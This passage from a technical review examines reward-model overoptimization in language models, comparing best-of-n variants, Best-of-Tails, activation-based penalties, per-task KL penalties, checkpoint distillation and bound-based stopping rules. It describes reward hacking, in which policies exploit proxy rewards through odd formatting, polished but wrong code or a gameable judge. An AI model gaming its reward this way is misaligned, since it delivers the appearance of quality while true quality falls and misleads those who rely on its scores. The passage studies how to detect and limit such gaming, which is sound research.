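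This efficiency doesn't prevent a loss of gold reward, and someone still has to choose μ. On any one prompt, the expected gold reward of Best-of-Poisson is a weighted average of V(n) at different budgets, so it can't exceed V(n) at the best fixed budget.

### One temperature for different errors

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one temperature can suit several kinds of error in robotics. The study used a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, and at each decision the model proposed 75 short action sequences. A simulator predicted the result of each sequence and scored it for safety and progress. The robot then carried out the selected sequence in a second, accurate simulator.

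They added three kinds of error to the scoring simulator. One was noise with a standard deviation of 10 cm in the predicted object positions, and the other two made the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly. For soft best-of-n, they tried four sharpness levels (0.5, 2, 8 and 16), where sharpness is 1/T after rescaling the scores. The table gives the level they highlighted for each error. Safe completion means finishing the task without breaking a safety constraint.

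| Error in the scoring simulator | Best-of-75: safe completion | Best-of-75: violations | Highlighted sharpness | Soft: safe completion | Soft: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm too weak | 48.7% | 7.8% | 16 | 53.0% | 5.2% |
| Arm too strong | 47.8% | 9.5% | 8 | 52.2% | 7.2% |
| Noisy positions | 44.5% | 9.8% | 2 | 45.8% | 8.2% |

Without selection, safe completion was 43.8% and violations were 10.3%. No single sharpness was best for both measures under every kind of error. Each setting had 600 episodes, so each completion rate has a margin of error of about ±3 points, and even the larger improvements could be partly luck.

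Choosing the sharpness is difficult in practice because a team would first have to know which kind of error its verifier makes. Khattar and colleagues knew because they had introduced the errors themselves.

### Limiting how far selection can go

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, derived how the best n depends on the prompt. They measure regret, the expected gold reward of a good comparison policy minus that of the selected response. Two properties of the prompt determine their bound:

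- Coverage, C, measures how rare good responses are. It is the average, over the comparison policy's responses, of their probability under that policy divided by their probability under the reference policy. If the reference policy is right 10% of the time and the comparison policy gives the same correct answers in the same proportions, C is 10. A larger C means worse coverage.
- Reward-model error, ε, is the root mean square difference between proxy and gold reward over the reference policy's responses.

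If R is the highest possible reward and n is large enough, the regret of best-of-n is at most a constant times

R · C · log(R/ε) / n + ε√n.

The first term falls with n because a larger sample is more likely to include a good response. The second term rises because best-of-n can make a response up to n times as likely as it was under the reference policy. The mean squared error on the selected responses can therefore be up to nε², so the typical error can be up to ε√n.

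The two terms balance when n is about (R · C · log(R/ε) / ε)^(2/3). Ignoring the logarithm, this n becomes four times larger if good responses are eight times rarer, and four times smaller if the reward model's error is eight times larger. Both changes may occur on a difficult prompt, in which case their effects cancel. This fits the mixed evidence on whether harder tasks peak earlier.

The formula can't be used to set the budget for a new prompt, because neither C nor ε is observable without gold rewards. It also minimizes a worst-case bound, so the gold reward may actually peak at a different budget. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to know where overoptimization begins, especially for an individual prompt.

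They therefore propose a rule called inference-time pessimism, which separates the number of draws from the strength of selection. Each response gets the weight

max(0, r − c) / b,

where b is the strength setting and c is a cutoff that makes the average weight equal to 1. The system then picks a response at random, approximately in proportion to the weights. Suppose four responses score 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0. With b = 0.3, the cutoff is 0.3 and the chances are 0%, 8%, 33% and 58%. With b = 0.1, the cutoff rises to 0.65 and the top two responses get 12.5% and 87.5%.

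Under this rule, no response can become more than about R/b times as likely as under the reference policy, however many responses the system draws. The regret bound for a given b, again up to constants, is

ε√C + bC + ε²/b,

which doesn't contain n. Once n is large enough, extra draws only bring the selection closer to its intended distribution. Huang and colleagues call this property scaling-monotonic, but it doesn't mean that gold reward never falls as n grows. If the rule does better than its guarantee at a small n, gold reward can decline from there, though not below the guaranteed level.

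The best b is about ε/√C, which depends on the same two unknown quantities as the best n. But with the right b, the rule can achieve a regret of about ε√C, which best-of-n can't match in general at any n. Even when coverage is good, the worst-case regret of best-of-n is at least on the order of ε^(2/3), ignoring logarithms. For an ε of 0.001, that is roughly 0.01, compared with roughly 0.001 for the rule.

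The pessimistic rule's measured benefits were smaller than the theory might suggest. With the Phi-3-Mini policy and the weak OASST reward model, best-of-n at 8,192 draws lowered GSM8K accuracy by 5.6% relative to the policy's own, while the pessimistic rule raised it by 0.9%. With the larger ARMO reward model, best-of-n gained 13.1% and the pessimistic rule 12.4%. Many differences across tasks and reward models were not statistically significant. The comparison favored the pessimistic rule, since Huang and colleagues reported its results at the best b but did not tune n for best-of-n. Yu and colleagues consider the rule too conservative and say it struggles to beat best-of-n with a well-chosen n.

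### Best-of-Tails

Best-of-Tails, the method of Hsu and colleagues, sets the softness separately for each prompt by looking at the highest proxy scores. It has five steps:

1. Draw N responses and rescale their scores to between 0 and 1, where 1 is the highest score the reward model can give.
2. Take the K highest scores, with K equal to about √N, and compute the Hill estimate, k = (1/K) · Σ log[ (1 − r₍K+1₎) / (1 − r₍i₎) ]. Here r₍i₎ is the i-th highest score and the sum runs from i = 1 to K.
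3. Compute α(x) = 1 + k/(k + k₀), where k₀ is a constant. This α has nothing to do with the coefficient in Gao and colleagues' equations.
4. Give each response the weight [1 + (α − 1) · r/T]^(1/(α − 1)).
5. Return a response at random in proportion to the weights.

The Hill estimate measures how densely the scores cluster near the maximum. In the underlying model, the share of responses within a distance u of the maximum is about u^(1/k). If k is 2, about 10% of responses score within 0.01 of the maximum, but if k is 0.5, only about 0.01% do.

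When k is small, α is close to 1 and the weights approach exp(r/T), as in soft best-of-n. When k is large, α is close to 2 and the weights approach 1 + r/T, which rises linearly with the score, as in the pessimistic rule, but has no cutoff.

The following example uses K = 2, k₀ = 0.5 and T = 0.01. With so few scores it only illustrates the arithmetic.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Three highest scores | 0.60, 0.55, 0.50 | 0.98, 0.95, 0.80 |
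| Hill estimate k | 0.16 | 1.84 |
| α | 1.25 | 1.79 |
| Weight of the top response relative to the third | 2.0 | 1.3 |

For prompt A, the two terms of the Hill estimate are log(0.50/0.40) = 0.22 and log(0.50/0.45) = 0.11, which average 0.16. Soft best-of-n at the same temperature would make the top response more than 20,000 times as likely as the third on either prompt. Best-of-Tails favors the top response far less on both prompts, and least on prompt B, where the scores are crowded near the maximum.

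The rule selects most sharply as T approaches zero, when the weights become proportional to r^(1 + k₀/k). Hsu and colleagues set k₀ to the median of k over a set of prompts, so the exponent is 2 for a prompt with the median k. For that prompt, a response that scores 0.9 is at most 3.2 times as likely to be selected as one that scores 0.5.

Using the median avoids the need for gold labels, but it means that half the prompts always get an α above 1.5, whether the reward model is excellent or useless. The method can therefore adjust for differences between prompts but not for the reward model's overall reliability.

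Hsu and colleagues justify the adaptation with a regret bound that weighs the gain in proxy reward against a penalty for distorting the reference policy. When many scores lie near the maximum, the penalty for exponential weights grows without limit as T falls, while the penalty for linear weights stays bounded. When high scores are rare, exponential weights gain more proxy reward. But the bound summarizes the reward model's errors in a single average, ε, so it doesn't reflect whether they occur among the top-scored responses. It is also only an upper bound, so a smaller value for one rule doesn't guarantee lower regret.

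In experiments on GSM8K, MMLU, MATH and AlpacaFarm, Best-of-Tails reached higher gold reward than the pessimistic rule and did not decline at large N as best-of-n and soft best-of-n did. Its advantage varied, as it beat every alternative on MATH with a Mistral policy and a Gemma reward model but only matched best-of-n or the pessimistic rule in the two combinations described earlier.

Hsu and colleagues examined the settings on GSM8K with one policy and one reward model. A very large k₀ made the method behave like soft best-of-n, and a very small one made it behave like the pessimistic rule. A value near the median did better than both. They acknowledge that k₀ and K need validation and that the formula for α is a heuristic.

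They also warn that the Hill estimate can be unreliable with fewer than about 50 responses. Its relative standard error is roughly 1/√K, or 38% at N = 49 and 18% at N = 1,024. The estimate can also be misleading when scores form several clusters, which could easily happen when correct and incorrect answers score very differently.

The estimate also depends on the assumed maximum score, and many learned reward models don't have one. If the maximum for prompt B were twice as high, the rescaled scores would be 0.49, 0.475 and 0.40, and k would fall from 1.84 to 0.15.

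### What proxy scores can't reveal

A rule that uses only proxy scores must apply the same amount of selection to two prompts with identical scores, even when the best amount differs. Suppose the 10% of responses with the highest proxy scores are correct on one prompt and the rest are wrong, while the reverse is true on the other. Every extra draw helps on the first prompt, but the second does best with no selection.

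Gui and colleagues make the same point about tasks with right and wrong answers. Best-of-n performance depends on the ratio of correct to incorrect responses at each score, which the overall distribution of scores doesn't determine. A rule based on scores can work only if, for the reward models in use, the shape of the distribution happens to be related to which scores the errors receive.

Khattar and colleagues found a similar limit in the robot experiments. They filtered out every action the faulty simulator predicted to be unsafe, then chose the best remaining action for the task. With noisy object positions, the number of unsafe actions that passed the filter rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. The simulator had scored all of these actions as perfectly safe, so no rule based on its safety predictions could have removed them.

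Score spread did poorly in Gui and colleagues' data, which adds some evidence against relying on scores. But this was not a test of Best-of-Tails, which uses the Hill estimate and softens selection without changing N. Gui and colleagues say they couldn't run a controlled comparison because their data lacked the normalization the method needs.

The theories seem to disagree about heavy tails partly because they use the term differently. For Hsu and colleagues, a prompt has a heavy tail if many responses score close to the maximum. The theory of error tails described earlier uses the term for errors whose extreme values are unusually common. An easy prompt with many excellent responses can have a heavy tail in the first sense even if the reward model makes no errors.

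Best-of-Tails can also treat a prompt as ordinary when one of its scores is an enormous error. Suppose the maximum possible score is 100 and the three highest scores are 60, 3 and 2, where the 60 is the error. After rescaling, k is 0.45, which is below the k₀ of 0.5 used above, so Best-of-Tails would treat the prompt as ordinary. At T = 0.01, it would make the erroneous response about 190 times as likely as the response that scored 3.

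A direct test would draw several hundred responses to each of many prompts, label them all, and check whether k predicts the budget or softness that works best for each prompt. Hsu and colleagues instead report averages over whole benchmarks. Those results support Best-of-Tails as a selection rule, but a softer rule can improve the average without identifying which prompts need it.

### Penalizing unfamiliar responses

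Yu and colleagues use information from inside the reward model as well as its scores. They assume that the reward model is accurate on typical responses and makes its worst errors on unusual ones. Their method, caution, estimates how unusual each response is:

1. Sample ordinary responses from the policy. These need no labels.
2. Train a small network, the predictor, to reproduce the activations of one of the reward model's hidden layers on these responses.
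3. For a new response, measure the squared difference between the predicted and actual activations. A large difference suggests that the response is unlike the training examples.
4. Subtract a multiple of this difference from the proxy reward and return the response with the highest result.

For each response, caution adds computation of the same order as scoring it with the reward model. It doesn't change the number of draws. It is meant to move bad responses down the ranking, rather than to stop sampling before they reach the top.

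Yu and colleagues trained the predictor only on responses to GSM8K training questions and tested it on three benchmarks. The table gives the highest accuracy at any n, then the accuracy at n = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

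On GSM8K, caution raised peak accuracy by 3.3 points and accuracy at 512 draws by 9.6 points. Yu and colleagues say that accuracy under caution rises steadily with the number of draws, but their figures include a 1.5-point drop after the peak, so caution made overoptimization much milder but did not eliminate it.

On the other two benchmarks, selection worked better with the penalty alone, without the reward model's score. Adding the score to the penalty lowered performance by 11 points on BIG-Bench Hard at n = 512. The right penalty strength, like the right n, therefore differs between tasks.

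Yu and colleagues varied the strength on GSM8K, from 0 (reward model only) to 1 (penalty only):

| Strength | Peak accuracy | Accuracy at n = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.9% | 71.2% |
| 0.2 | 79.5% | 72.5% |
| 0.4 | 80.3% | 76.0% |
| 0.6 | 81.5% | 80.2% |
| 0.8 | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| 1 | 81.3% | 79.8% |

Any strength from 0.6 up works well on this task, so the method doesn't need precise tuning there. Yu and colleagues expect the best strength to be higher where the reward model is less reliable, but a team can't measure that reliability without some gold labels.

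The predictor's design also affects accuracy. Predictors with the reward model's full architecture reproduced its activations best but had lower accuracy at n = 512 (78.4–80.2%) than simpler ones (81.3–82.2%). Yu and colleagues think the larger predictors also became too good at reproducing the activations of unusual responses. Replacing the reward model's activations with those of a random network reduced accuracy to at most 74.9%.

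Part of the benefit probably comes from formatting. The long, wrong GSM8K answer that ranked first out of 1,000 by proxy reward fell to 996th with the penalty. On a different problem, a short, correct answer in the required format rose from 976th to first. A penalty on unusual responses should work well when exploits look unusual. It may do little against the polished but incorrect programs that caused the failures on MBPP+, because those could look typical. It could also reject an excellent response for being original. Yu and colleagues tested only reasoning benchmarks, so neither possibility has been measured.

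### Adapting n to save compute

Other methods change n for each prompt without gold labels, but they do it to save time and compute. AdaBoN (2025) draws a first batch of responses to every prompt in a large set, then uses the proxy scores to divide the remaining budget among the prompts. The optimal stopping method described at the start is also meant to save time and compute.

Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, also account for waiting time. Their system draws one batch, then uses the batch's best proxy score and duration to decide whether to draw a second batch and how large to make it. It converts each score to a percentile among the policy's responses to the same prompt, so the same settings can apply to tasks with different reward scales.

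If the best response so far is at percentile u and the system draws m more, the expected rise in the best percentile is

(1 − u) − (1 − u^(m+1)) / (m + 1).

With eight more draws, the expected rise is 0.29 if u is 0.6 but only 0.03 if u is 0.9. The system draws the second batch if the expected rise is worth more than the predicted compute and delay. In simulations on a preference benchmark, the method reached the same proxy reward as best-of-n with less compute and delay combined.

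Gold reward doesn't appear in this calculation. A slow server makes a second batch less likely, so the same prompt can get less selection at a busy time of day, which may happen to raise or lower quality. A team can limit the risk by using a labeled budget cap as the maximum number of draws, so that the adaptive rule never selects more strongly than best-of-n at the cap.

Without a cap, cheaper compute can lower quality. In the earlier example, gold reward equals the proxy percentile except in the top 1%, where responses are worthless. Suppose a system draws one response at a time and stops when the expected rise in percentile from another draw is less than the cost of the draw. The expected rise is (1 − u)²/2, where u is the highest percentile so far, written as a fraction. At a cost of 0.01, the system stops once a response passes the 86th percentile, and average gold reward is 0.86. If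 draws become ten times cheaper, it continues until a response passes the 96th percentile. The average proxy percentile of the returned response then rises from 93 to 98, while average gold reward falls to 0.76.

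## What can be stopped separately when the policy is trained?

A best-of-n system can use a different n for every prompt, but a training checkpoint has a single set of weights for all tasks. A team can measure where gold reward peaks on each task, but ending the run ends it for all of them. To give tasks different stopping points, the team has to penalize some tasks more heavily during training, keep several checkpoints, or weaken the effect of training when the model answers. Some developers now train a specialist for each domain and combine the specialists into one model. This comes closest to stopping each task separately, but the evidence for it is benchmark scores at a few checkpoints, not gold-reward curves.

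### One checkpoint, several tasks

The KL divergence of a training run is an average over prompts. If half the prompts are code and half are chat, a checkpoint with a KL divergence of 20 nats on code and 100 on chat has an average of 60. In the earlier example, the reinforcement learning peaks were at 7.4 nats for code and 403 for chat. This checkpoint would be well past the peak on code and far short of it on chat, but the average can't show either problem. A team can compute KL divergence for each task without gold labels by averaging the same log probability ratios over that task's prompts.

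Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, report what may be such a checkpoint. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model against a reward model of human preferences and tested it on two parts of the chat benchmark ArenaHard. Between steps 100 and 160, the score on hard prompts fell from 81.7 to 80.7, while the score on creative writing rose from 68.6 to 71.2. The one-point fall could be noise, but the extra training did not raise both scores.

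Results can also diverge between questions within one subject. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics and grouped the test questions by the model's accuracy before this training. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the five groups.

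| Initial accuracy of the group | Step 0 | Step 250 | Step 500 | Step 750 | Step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | 11.7 | 15.2 | 14.9 | 13.9 | 14.3 |
| 40–60% | 49.1 | 57.7 | 58.3 | 55.8 | 56.2 |
| Above 80% | 83.0 | 87.0 | 88.0 | 87.2 | 87.9 |

Accuracy was highest at step 250 on the hardest questions and was still near its peak at step 1,000 on the easiest. The differences are small, and errors in a learned reward model cannot explain them because the reward came from an answer checker.

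Tasks also affect one another during training. *Harmony in Diversity* (2026) describes the usual goal of multi-domain reinforcement learning as maximizing a weighted sum of one shared policy's average rewards in each domain. In *One Step, One Lead* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model trained on four domains together did clearly worse in mathematics, chat and instruction following than models trained on one domain each, and slightly worse in code. However, training on one domain alone commonly damages other skills, according to *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), so a model trained only on mathematics may get worse at code.

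A task's best step in a joint run therefore depends on the other tasks in the mixture, so a team can't copy it from a run on that task alone.

### Does a KL penalty do the same job as stopping early?

A KL penalty lowers the reward by λ times the KL divergence, where λ is the penalty's strength. Gao and colleagues varied λ with a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. At any KL divergence, the gold reward was the same whatever the penalty. A stronger penalty only made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, so stopping an unpenalized run at that divergence would have given the same gold reward.

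The penalized policies did get more proxy reward at the same KL divergence, so they differed from the unpenalized ones. leogao guessed that the extra steps a penalized run takes to reach a given divergence "do something weird". Gao and colleagues warned that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. leogao later told readers that the effect had appeared in other environments but not in some other settings, and expressed less confidence in it than in the paper's other results.

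Later experiments support the doubts. Ackermann and colleagues trained policies on AlpacaFarm prompts and used early stopping in every run, with or without a penalty. The table gives the percentage of responses that a GPT-4.1 Nano judge preferred to the reference answers.

| Policy size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
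| 1.5 billion | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| 3 billion | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |

The penalty added between 4 and 9 points here, more than it should have if it were only a form of early stopping. Part of this gain could come from tuning the penalty strength, since the runs without a penalty had no such setting to tune. Gao and colleagues also used a different training algorithm, PPO, which already discourages large departures from a recent version of the policy and so slows the growth of KL divergence. The method of Ackermann and colleagues has no such restraint, so an explicit penalty may have a larger effect.

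Ackermann and colleagues propose gradient regularization, which penalizes steep gradients instead of distance from the reference policy. They argue that exploits often sit on sharp peaks of the proxy reward, where a small change in the response changes the score a lot. In one run with a language model as judge, the gradient grew as true accuracy collapsed. A team could monitor the gradient without gold labels, perhaps separately for each task, but Ackermann and colleagues warn that this would miss exploits on a flat part of the proxy reward.

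They also tested a KL penalty whose reference policy is replaced by the current policy at regular intervals. On Reddit summaries, with a large reward model supplying gold reward, this raised a 1-billion-parameter policy's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%. In theory, a penalty of strength λ with i resets has the same optimal policy as an ordinary penalty of strength λ/i. But none of the penalty strengths they tried without resets matched the gold reward reached with them. So in this setting, gold reward depended on both the KL divergence and how training reached it.

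### A penalty for each task

Even with the same penalty strength, different tasks end up at different distances. Suppose the proxy scores of the reference policy's responses are normally distributed with standard deviation s. The best policy under the penalty gives each response its original probability times exp(r/λ), where r is its proxy reward. This raises the average score by s²/λ and produces a KL divergence of

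s²/(2λ²).

With λ = 0.5, a task whose scores have a standard deviation of 1 ends at 2 nats, and a task with a standard deviation of 2 ends at 8. The difference comes from the spread of the scores, which need not be related to where gold reward peaks.

To stop task i at its own peak, the team would instead set λᵢ = sᵢ/(√2·dᵢ*). If the scores for code and chat both had a standard deviation of 1, λ would be about 0.26 for the example peak of 7.4 nats and 0.035 for the peak of 403 nats. This calculation assumes that training reaches the best policy for every task, which shared weights may prevent. A more practical method would be to give each task a target KL divergence, then raise its penalty whenever the task exceeds the target and lower it otherwise. Both methods require gold labels to find the peak.

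There is good evidence that tasks need different strengths. On grade-school mathematics problems, Ackermann and colleagues found that a penalty helped when a small language model judged the answers and did not help when a rule checked them:

| Source of reward | Policy size | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer checker | 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Answer checker | 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% |
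| Language model judge | 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Language model judge | 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% |

Training on checked mathematics and judged chat in one run with one penalty could therefore limit improvement in mathematics or let the policy exploit the judge in chat.

Strong penalties also reduced accuracy in two experiments with mathematical training. In *PrAg-PO* (2026), a stronger penalty delayed the collapse of training but gave substantially lower accuracy. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) compared strengths of 0, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, and the strongest penalty substantially reduced accuracy in mathematics. In coding, the weaker penalties gave higher accuracy, while the strongest gave the highest coverage, which usually means the share of problems that the model solves at least once in many attempts. The best strength depended on the measure as well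 as the task.

Some developers already vary the strength of the penalty, but for other reasons. Yang, Liu and colleagues used a strength of 0.03 when training on human preferences, to preserve skills in other domains, and no penalty in their instruction-following and long-context stages. *expo* (2026) adjusts the strength to each batch's average accuracy, so that the policy can move further when accuracy is low. *GuirlVG* (2025), which trains models to locate items on a screen, multiplies the penalty by the fraction of the maximum reward received.

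Both adaptive rules tighten the penalty as reward rises, and were designed for rewards that a program can check. A learned reward model can give a high score to a good response or to a successful exploit, so the same rule might limit training on a task where the policy is still improving.

### Separate stops, then one model

A team can avoid tuning penalties by saving a checkpoint at each task's gold-reward peak. The system then sends each prompt to the checkpoint for its task, though it can misclassify prompts, as it can when each task has its own best-of-n budget. Storing several large models is expensive, but the team can instead train an adapter for each task, a small set of added weights that leaves the main model unchanged. If each adapter has its own training run, the team can stop it at its own step without affecting the others.

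Yang, Liu and colleagues used separate stopping points while training a single model. They trained on one domain or group of domains at a time, so each stage could have its own length: about 180 steps for instruction following, 70 for a group of three domains and 30 for human preferences. They stopped training on long documents after about 30 steps because responses then became rapidly longer.

Partway through this sequence, they chose the strongest checkpoint for each kind of benchmark as a teacher. The teacher for mathematics was the model before any reinforcement learning, so in effect mathematics stopped at step zero. The student model then learned from all the teachers by distillation:

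1. The student writes a response to a prompt.
2. The teacher for that prompt's domain computes the probability it would have given to each token, meaning each word or piece of a word.
3. Training makes a token more likely if the teacher gave it a higher probability than the student did, and less likely if the teacher gave it a lower one.

The training signal shrinks to zero as the student approaches its teacher. This is an advantage over training on a proxy reward, which keeps pushing the policy after gold reward has peaked. If the code teacher's training was stopped when gold reward on code peaked, the signal does not push the student past that point.

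After 52 steps of distillation, the student scored 85.5 on ArenaHard's hard prompts and 71.0 on creative writing. Training directly on the preference reward took 160 steps to reach 80.7 and 71.2. These scores don't show how close each teacher was to its gold-reward peak, since the teachers were chosen only from saved checkpoints. If a team reports results on the same benchmarks it used to choose the teachers, the winner's curse will inflate the scores.

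*Connect the Dots* (2026) also trains on each domain separately before distilling three domains into one 27-billion-parameter model. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compares joint training with combining specialists by merging their weights. Merging needs no further training, but it does not ensure that the merged model stays at each specialist's stopping point.

Dropping a task from a joint run once its gold reward peaks, as Koh and colleagues did with datasets in supervised fine-tuning, takes less compute. In reinforcement learning, this ends direct optimization of that task's proxy reward, but training on the remaining tasks still changes the shared weights. Quality on the dropped task may then fall through forgetting, or the policy may keep learning the same exploit if another task rewards it. For example, training on chat could keep making code answers longer after code is dropped.

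A team could keep the dropped task's prompts in the run and penalize the policy for moving away from the checkpoint where performance on that task peaked, but a penalty may not be the best way to preserve skills. In *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, five runs that mixed some earlier training data into mathematical training all kept higher accuracy on general-knowledge questions than any run with a KL penalty.

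### Adjusting the policy after training

A team can also train past some tasks' peaks and move the policy partway back for those tasks. One way is to interpolate the weights:

weights(t) = reference weights + t · (trained weights − reference weights).

The interpolated policy is the reference policy at t = 0 and the trained policy at t = 1. For small changes, its KL divergence from the reference grows with the square of t, so t = 0.5 gives about a quarter of the trained policy's divergence. If training changed only an adapter, multiplying the adapter's contribution by t gives the interpolated weights exactly. One system could then use t = 1 for chat and t = 0.4 for code.

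Training generally doesn't pass through the interpolated policy, so a peak measured along the training run doesn't give the right t. The team has to generate and label responses at several values of t for each task. This still takes much less work than repeating the training with several penalties.

Decoding-time realignment combines the probabilities of the two policies instead of their weights. The system gives each possible next token a probability proportional to

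(reference probability)^(1−t) · (trained probability)^t.

If the reference policy gives two tokens probabilities of 50% each and the trained policy gives them 90% and 10%, the combined probabilities at t = 0.5 are 75% and 25%. If the trained policy is the best one under a penalty of strength λ, combining the probabilities of whole responses in this way gives exactly the best policy for strength λ/t. Setting t = 0.5 then has the same effect as training with twice the penalty. Combining token by token only approximates this, because the system has to rescale the probabilities at every token.

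The setting t can change with every prompt, so decoding-time realignment gives a trained policy much of the flexibility of best-of-n. It requires running both models, which roughly doubles the computation if they are the same size. The problem from the previous section also remains, because choosing t for a single prompt requires some evidence of where that prompt's gold reward peaks.

### Stopping with a bound instead of gold labels

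All of these methods need gold labels to locate each task's peak. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule that instead needs an upper bound on how much the proxy and gold rewards can differ. The paper treats the two rewards as vectors and measures their difference as the angle θ between them. When θ is zero, both rewards rank all policies the same way.

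They describe a policy by a vector η, which records how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. Average reward is then the product η · R, where R is the vector of rewards. Training moves η, and the rule stops it before the first update for which

(rise in average proxy reward) / (distance moved by η) < sin θ · ‖R‖.

Here ‖R‖ is the length of the proxy's vector, leaving out any part that no policy can affect. It is also the fastest possible rise in proxy reward per unit of distance. The reason for the condition is geometric:

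1. If an update moves η at an angle φ to the proxy reward, proxy reward rises by cos φ · ‖R‖ per unit of distance.
2. The gold reward is within θ of the proxy, so the update moves η at an angle of at most φ + θ to the gold reward.
3. Gold reward can fall only if that angle exceeds 90°, and φ + θ exceeds 90° exactly when cos φ is less than sin θ.

For a bound of 30°, sin θ is 0.5, so training stops when proxy reward rises at less than half its maximum rate. For a bound of 60°, it stops at 87% of the maximum. If each update raises proxy reward more slowly per unit of distance than the last, the rule finds the checkpoint with the best worst case over all gold rewards within the angle. (The pseudocode in the paper has the inequality reversed.)

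Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments such as grids and decision trees, with 30,400 combinations of environment, reward and settings. Without early stopping, gold reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. The rule prevented every fall, but the average loss of reward ranged from 10% to 44%, depending on the type and size of the environment. The loss tended to be smaller when the angle was small.

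The rule loses a lot of gold reward because it stops as soon as any gold reward within the bound could fall, even if the actual gold reward would keep rising. In the 80.7% of cases where gold reward never fell, stopping early could not have increased it. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a fall is essential. If the true angle exceeds the bound, the rule may give no protection.

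A different bound for each task would give each task its own stopping point. In the simplest case, a single prompt with a fixed list of possible responses, the cosine of the angle is the correlation between proxy and gold reward over that list. A correlation of 0.9 on chat gives an angle of 26°, and training can continue until the rate at which proxy reward rises falls to 44% of its maximum. A correlation of 0.5 on code gives an angle of 60°, and training has to stop when the rate falls to 87%. If a joint run has to be safe for both tasks, it needs the 60° bound, so unreliable proxy reward on code makes training stop earlier than chat requires and lose gold reward on chat.

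The correlation in this calculation counts every possible response equally, including the vast number that no sensible policy would write. A team can't estimate it from ordinary samples of the policy's responses, and a reward model that is accurate on those samples could still have a very large angle. The distance moved by η is also hard to measure when there are so many possible responses. For language models, the rule is therefore more useful for showing what a guarantee would require than for deciding when to stop in practice.

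### Training directly on preferences

Direct alignment methods have no separate reward model. They train the policy to raise the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues fitted the reinforcement learning equation to three such methods (DPO, IPO and SLiC) and tracked the policies during training. When the constraint on KL divergence was loose, the policies did best about 25% of the way through the first pass over the data and then declined. IPO was the least prone to this.

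Among models of the same size, neither loss nor accuracy on comparisons during training was clearly related to win rate, so these statistics did not help detect overoptimization. A length penalty did not prevent overoptimization.

The decline can occur because the comparisons leave much of the policy undetermined. Suppose the data contains two responses to a prompt, and each has beaten the other once. If the reference policy gave them equal probability, the loss is lowest whenever the trained policy also gives them equal probability. The loss is therefore equally low if the policy gives each of them 50%, or if it gives both almost nothing and puts nearly all the probability on a third response that nobody has judged.

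Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, found a similarly early peak on Reddit summaries, using a reward model to supply gold reward. Under a loose constraint, gold reward peaked after 30–40% of the data for most of the methods they tested. Their own method weights each comparison by how likely its two responses are under the current policy, relative to the reference policy. As the policy moves away from the responses in the data, the weights shrink and training gradually stops. This happened at a d of about 5.5, or 30 nats, and gold reward did not decline.

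Each comparison has its own weight, so training could fade out on code while it continues on chat within the same run. But the weights depend on how far the policy has moved, not on whether gold reward has peaked. For a task that peaks at 7 nats, fading out at 30 nats would be too late. The method also caps the weights. Nguyen and colleagues found that this cap affected both the win rate and the KL divergence, so it may also need to differ between tasks.

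### Refreshing the reward model

A team can try to move the tasks' peaks, rather than stop at them, by retraining the reward model on new comparisons during the run. Under the assumptions described earlier, Gao and colleagues' equation predicts that k rounds of retraining add βd log k to gold reward.

The gain is proportional to β, so it is largest on the tasks that otherwise lose the most from overoptimization. In the example, β is 0.5 for code and 0.25 for chat, so retraining would help code twice as much at any given distance. With k rounds, the peak is k times as far out in d. About seven rounds for code and one for chat would therefore bring their peaks close together, and a single checkpoint could suit both if the policy moved equally far on each.

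These predictions can't hold for many rounds. The equation also makes the peak k times as high, so four rounds would quadruple the greatest possible gain, which is impossible for a task where the policy already writes 60% of programs correctly. Retraining leaves α unchanged, which Gao and colleagues take to mean that it doesn't reduce the loss from random noise in the reward model's scores.

Each round needs new labels. If labelers compare the current checkpoint's responses with those of an earlier one, the team can use their choices both to train the next reward model and to check whether quality is still rising on each task.
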